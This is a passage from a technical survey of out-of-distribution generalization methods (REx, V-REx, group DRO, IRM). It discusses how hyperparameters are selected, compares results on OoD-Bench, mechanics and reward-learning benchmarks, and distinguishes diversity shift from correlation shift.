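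Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, by contrast, argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and they don't regard choosing them on the test environment as valid benchmarking. Krueger and colleagues also call access to the test environment methodologically inappropriate. The objection is decisive for a developer, who in practice can't tune on test data. A developer who did have labelled data from the new environment could add them to the training set. The new environment would then be a corner of the hull, and group DRO would cover it without negative weights.

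But the failure is partly due to the selection criterion. On Colored MNIST, the colour model has the lower average validation error, but by the earlier calculation the shape model has the lower MM-REx objective on the same examples whenever α exceeds 0.5. Selecting on a method's whole loss, including the penalty, would then choose the shape model, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention an earlier proposal to do this.

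This only works if the developer fixes α beforehand. The objective never falls as α grows, so minimizing it over α would always select the smallest available value. The developer has to choose α by judging how far new environments may differ, and in a fair experiment would do so before anyone looks at the test results. Researchers can still select settings on the test environment to check whether good ones exist at all, provided that they say that they did so and give every method the same number of queries.

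### A regression problem tuned without test data

In *Towards Out of Distribution Generalization for Problems in Mechanics*, Yuan, Park and Lejeune (2022) obtained large gains for REx without tuning on the test environments. They turned handwritten digits into simulated blocks of material, soft in the background and stiff where the digit is. The task was to predict how much elastic energy the block stores when stretched. The digit's maximum stiffness was 100 in one training environment and 90 in the other, and 75 or 50 in the test environments.

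They chose the penalty strength by validation error in the training environments, but excluded values so small that training looked the same as ERM. They raised the penalty when ERM's validation error stopped falling, which resembles the timing rule Krueger and colleagues derived from Colored MNIST. The table gives root mean squared errors for the average prediction of 15 training runs of a small convolutional network. In the third and fourth rows, the change in stiffness also shifted the stored energy.

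| Test environment | ERM | REx |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs shifted, stiffness up to 75 | 22.46 | 8.77 |
| Inputs shifted, stiffness up to 50 | 35.75 | 7.94 |
| Inputs and energy shifted, first test | 42.88 | 7.70 |
| Inputs and energy shifted, second test | 31.15 | 10.59 |

The stored energy has a standard deviation of about 45 in the second test environment, so ERM was not much better there than predicting the mean.

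In a third problem, Yuan and colleagues selected the training examples so that an irrelevant feature correlated with the stored energy. REx then brought no improvement with the same network, which fits the explanation of the Colored MNIST results. In the stiffness problem, one physical relationship holds in every environment, so a model that fits the training data well can also be accurate in unseen environments. When the training data contain a misleading feature, the model that fits them best may be the wrong one, and validation error in the training environments can't reveal this.

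No single method performed best throughout. When the blocks were shaped like letters instead of digits, a method that makes the gradients of the risks agree across environments usually had the lowest error. Yuan and colleagues did not test group DRO, so here too the comparison is between REx and pooled training.

### Separating new features from changed correlations

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, tested group DRO and V-REx side by side and sorted the datasets by type of shift. Let z stand for features that do not determine the label, such as background or style, and let p and q be the training and test distributions. Diversity shift comes from features that occur in only one of the two:

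D_div = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over z that occur in one distribution only.

Correlation shift comes from features that occur in both but have a different link with the label:

D_cor = ½ ∫ √(p(z)q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, over z that occur in both.

Correlation shift and diversity shift both lie between 0 and 1. If colour gives the wrong label 10% of the time in training and 90% at test, and the two colours are equally common, the correlation shift is 0.8 and the diversity shift is zero. Adding blue digits only at test would create diversity shift.

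Ye and colleagues estimate these numbers on real data by training a network to tell training examples from test examples, then comparing the distributions of its learned features. They estimated 0.67 for the colour shift above. The procedure needs labelled test data, so a developer can apply it only to pairs of existing environments before deployment.

No weighted combination of training environments can produce a feature that occurs in none of them, so neither ambiguity set covers a diversity shift that introduces one. An environment with a changed correlation can lie in the extrapolated set, and sometimes in the hull. Both methods should therefore help little under diversity shift, and V-REx should have an advantage under a strong correlation shift. The table lists test accuracies in percent. Terra Incognita contains camera-trap pictures from Beery and colleagues, Camelyon17 contains tissue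 slides from several hospitals, and NICO contains pictures of animals and vehicles in different settings.

| Dataset | Main shift | Selected on | ERM | Group DRO | V-REx |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PACS | diversity | training environments | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.8 |
| Office-Home | diversity | training environments | 63.3 | 63.2 | 63.5 |
| Terra Incognita | diversity | training environments | 42.6 | 36.8 | 40.7 |
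| Camelyon17 | diversity | a separate environment | 94.7 | 95.2 | 94.1 |
| Colored MNIST | correlation | test environment | 29.9 | 32.5 | 56.3 |
| CelebA, modified | correlation | test environment | 87.2 | 87.5 | 87.3 |
| NICO | correlation | a separate environment | 72.1 | 71.0 | 71.5 |

The results show the expected pattern, but V-REx has an advantage only on Colored MNIST, where Ye and colleagues selected models using the test environment. On CelebA and NICO, the three methods perform too similarly to rank. Ye and colleagues conclude that current methods are still largely vulnerable to misleading correlations.

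The summary score does not show the main contrast between group DRO and V-REx. A method gains a point on a dataset if it beats ERM by more than ERM's error bar and loses a point if it trails by more than that. Both methods score +1 under correlation shift and −1 under diversity shift, although V-REx's accuracy on Colored MNIST is 24 percentage points higher than group DRO's.

Network size and tuning also affect the results. In this comparison, which used an 18-layer network, group DRO was six points behind ERM on Terra Incognita, but it was level with ERM in DomainBed, which used a 50-layer network. V-REx was 12 points less accurate on Colored MNIST here than in the experiment by Krueger and colleagues. Its accuracy was close to the 55.2% that Eastwood and colleagues found without a warm-up.

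### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Newer results show the same split between correlation shift and diversity shift. Yoshida and Slavakis, who extrapolate the IRM penalty instead of the risk, tested their method on two datasets of each type. On the correlation-shift datasets, Colored MNIST and a similar dataset of coloured clothing, ERM reached 30.9% and 28.4% accuracy, while the version of their method with a variance penalty reached 68.1% and 74.8%. On the diversity-shift datasets, PACS and VLCS, the two methods differed by less than one percentage point.

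Yoshida and Slavakis also added extrapolation to two newer variants of IRM. The variance form raised average accuracy from 68.8% to 69.5% for the first variant and from 64.2% to 65.7% for the second. The minimax form lowered the first variant's accuracy to 67.6% and raised the second's to 65.5%. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. It was 36.8 points for ERM, 16.4 for the original IRM penalty, 16.1 for the variance form and 15.2 for the minimax form. So most of the improvement in calibration over ERM came from the IRM penalty, and extrapolation added a little. They compared their methods with ERM and versions of IRM, but not with V-REx or group DRO.

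Most work on group DRO has focused on groups that are present in training. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, from January 2026, calls it a standard tool for worst-group accuracy and applies it to problems grouped by difficulty. The gains that Jeong and colleagues report on Waterbirds and CelebA are also for groups present in training. These results are good evidence for group DRO when the test distribution is a mixture of known groups, but they don't show how it performs outside the convex hull of those groups.

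The evidence from reward learning has the same gap. In *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) infer a reward function from the behaviour of several experts, treating each expert as an environment. They argue that worst-case training over the experts would limit generalization to the convex hull, so they use the IRM penalty instead. To test the learned rewards, they trained simulated robots on them after changing physical properties such as body mass and friction. As the change in body mass grew, the penalty improved performance for three of five robots and did not harm the other two. But they compared it with an unpenalized reward and one with a smoothness penalty, not with worst-case training, so their argument about the hull remains untested. They also reported results at the best penalty strengths for each robot,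 which makes the results optimistic.

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (November 2026), a study of additive models with pairwise interactions, still distinguishes diversity shift from correlation shift. It lists benchmarks that now extend to medical images, satellite pictures and text.

OoD-Bench (2021) is probably still the clearest direct comparison of group DRO and V-REx on image data. It reports one large difference between them, on an artificial dataset with tuning on the test environment. Outside image classification, the evidence for going beyond the hull is stronger where researchers know what changed between environments. The best example is Shen and colleagues' gene-perturbation tests, in which DRIG had a lower worst-case error than group DRO. A more conclusive experiment would use several real environments, including one known to lie outside the hull because a correlation changed, and would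 fix α before the test.
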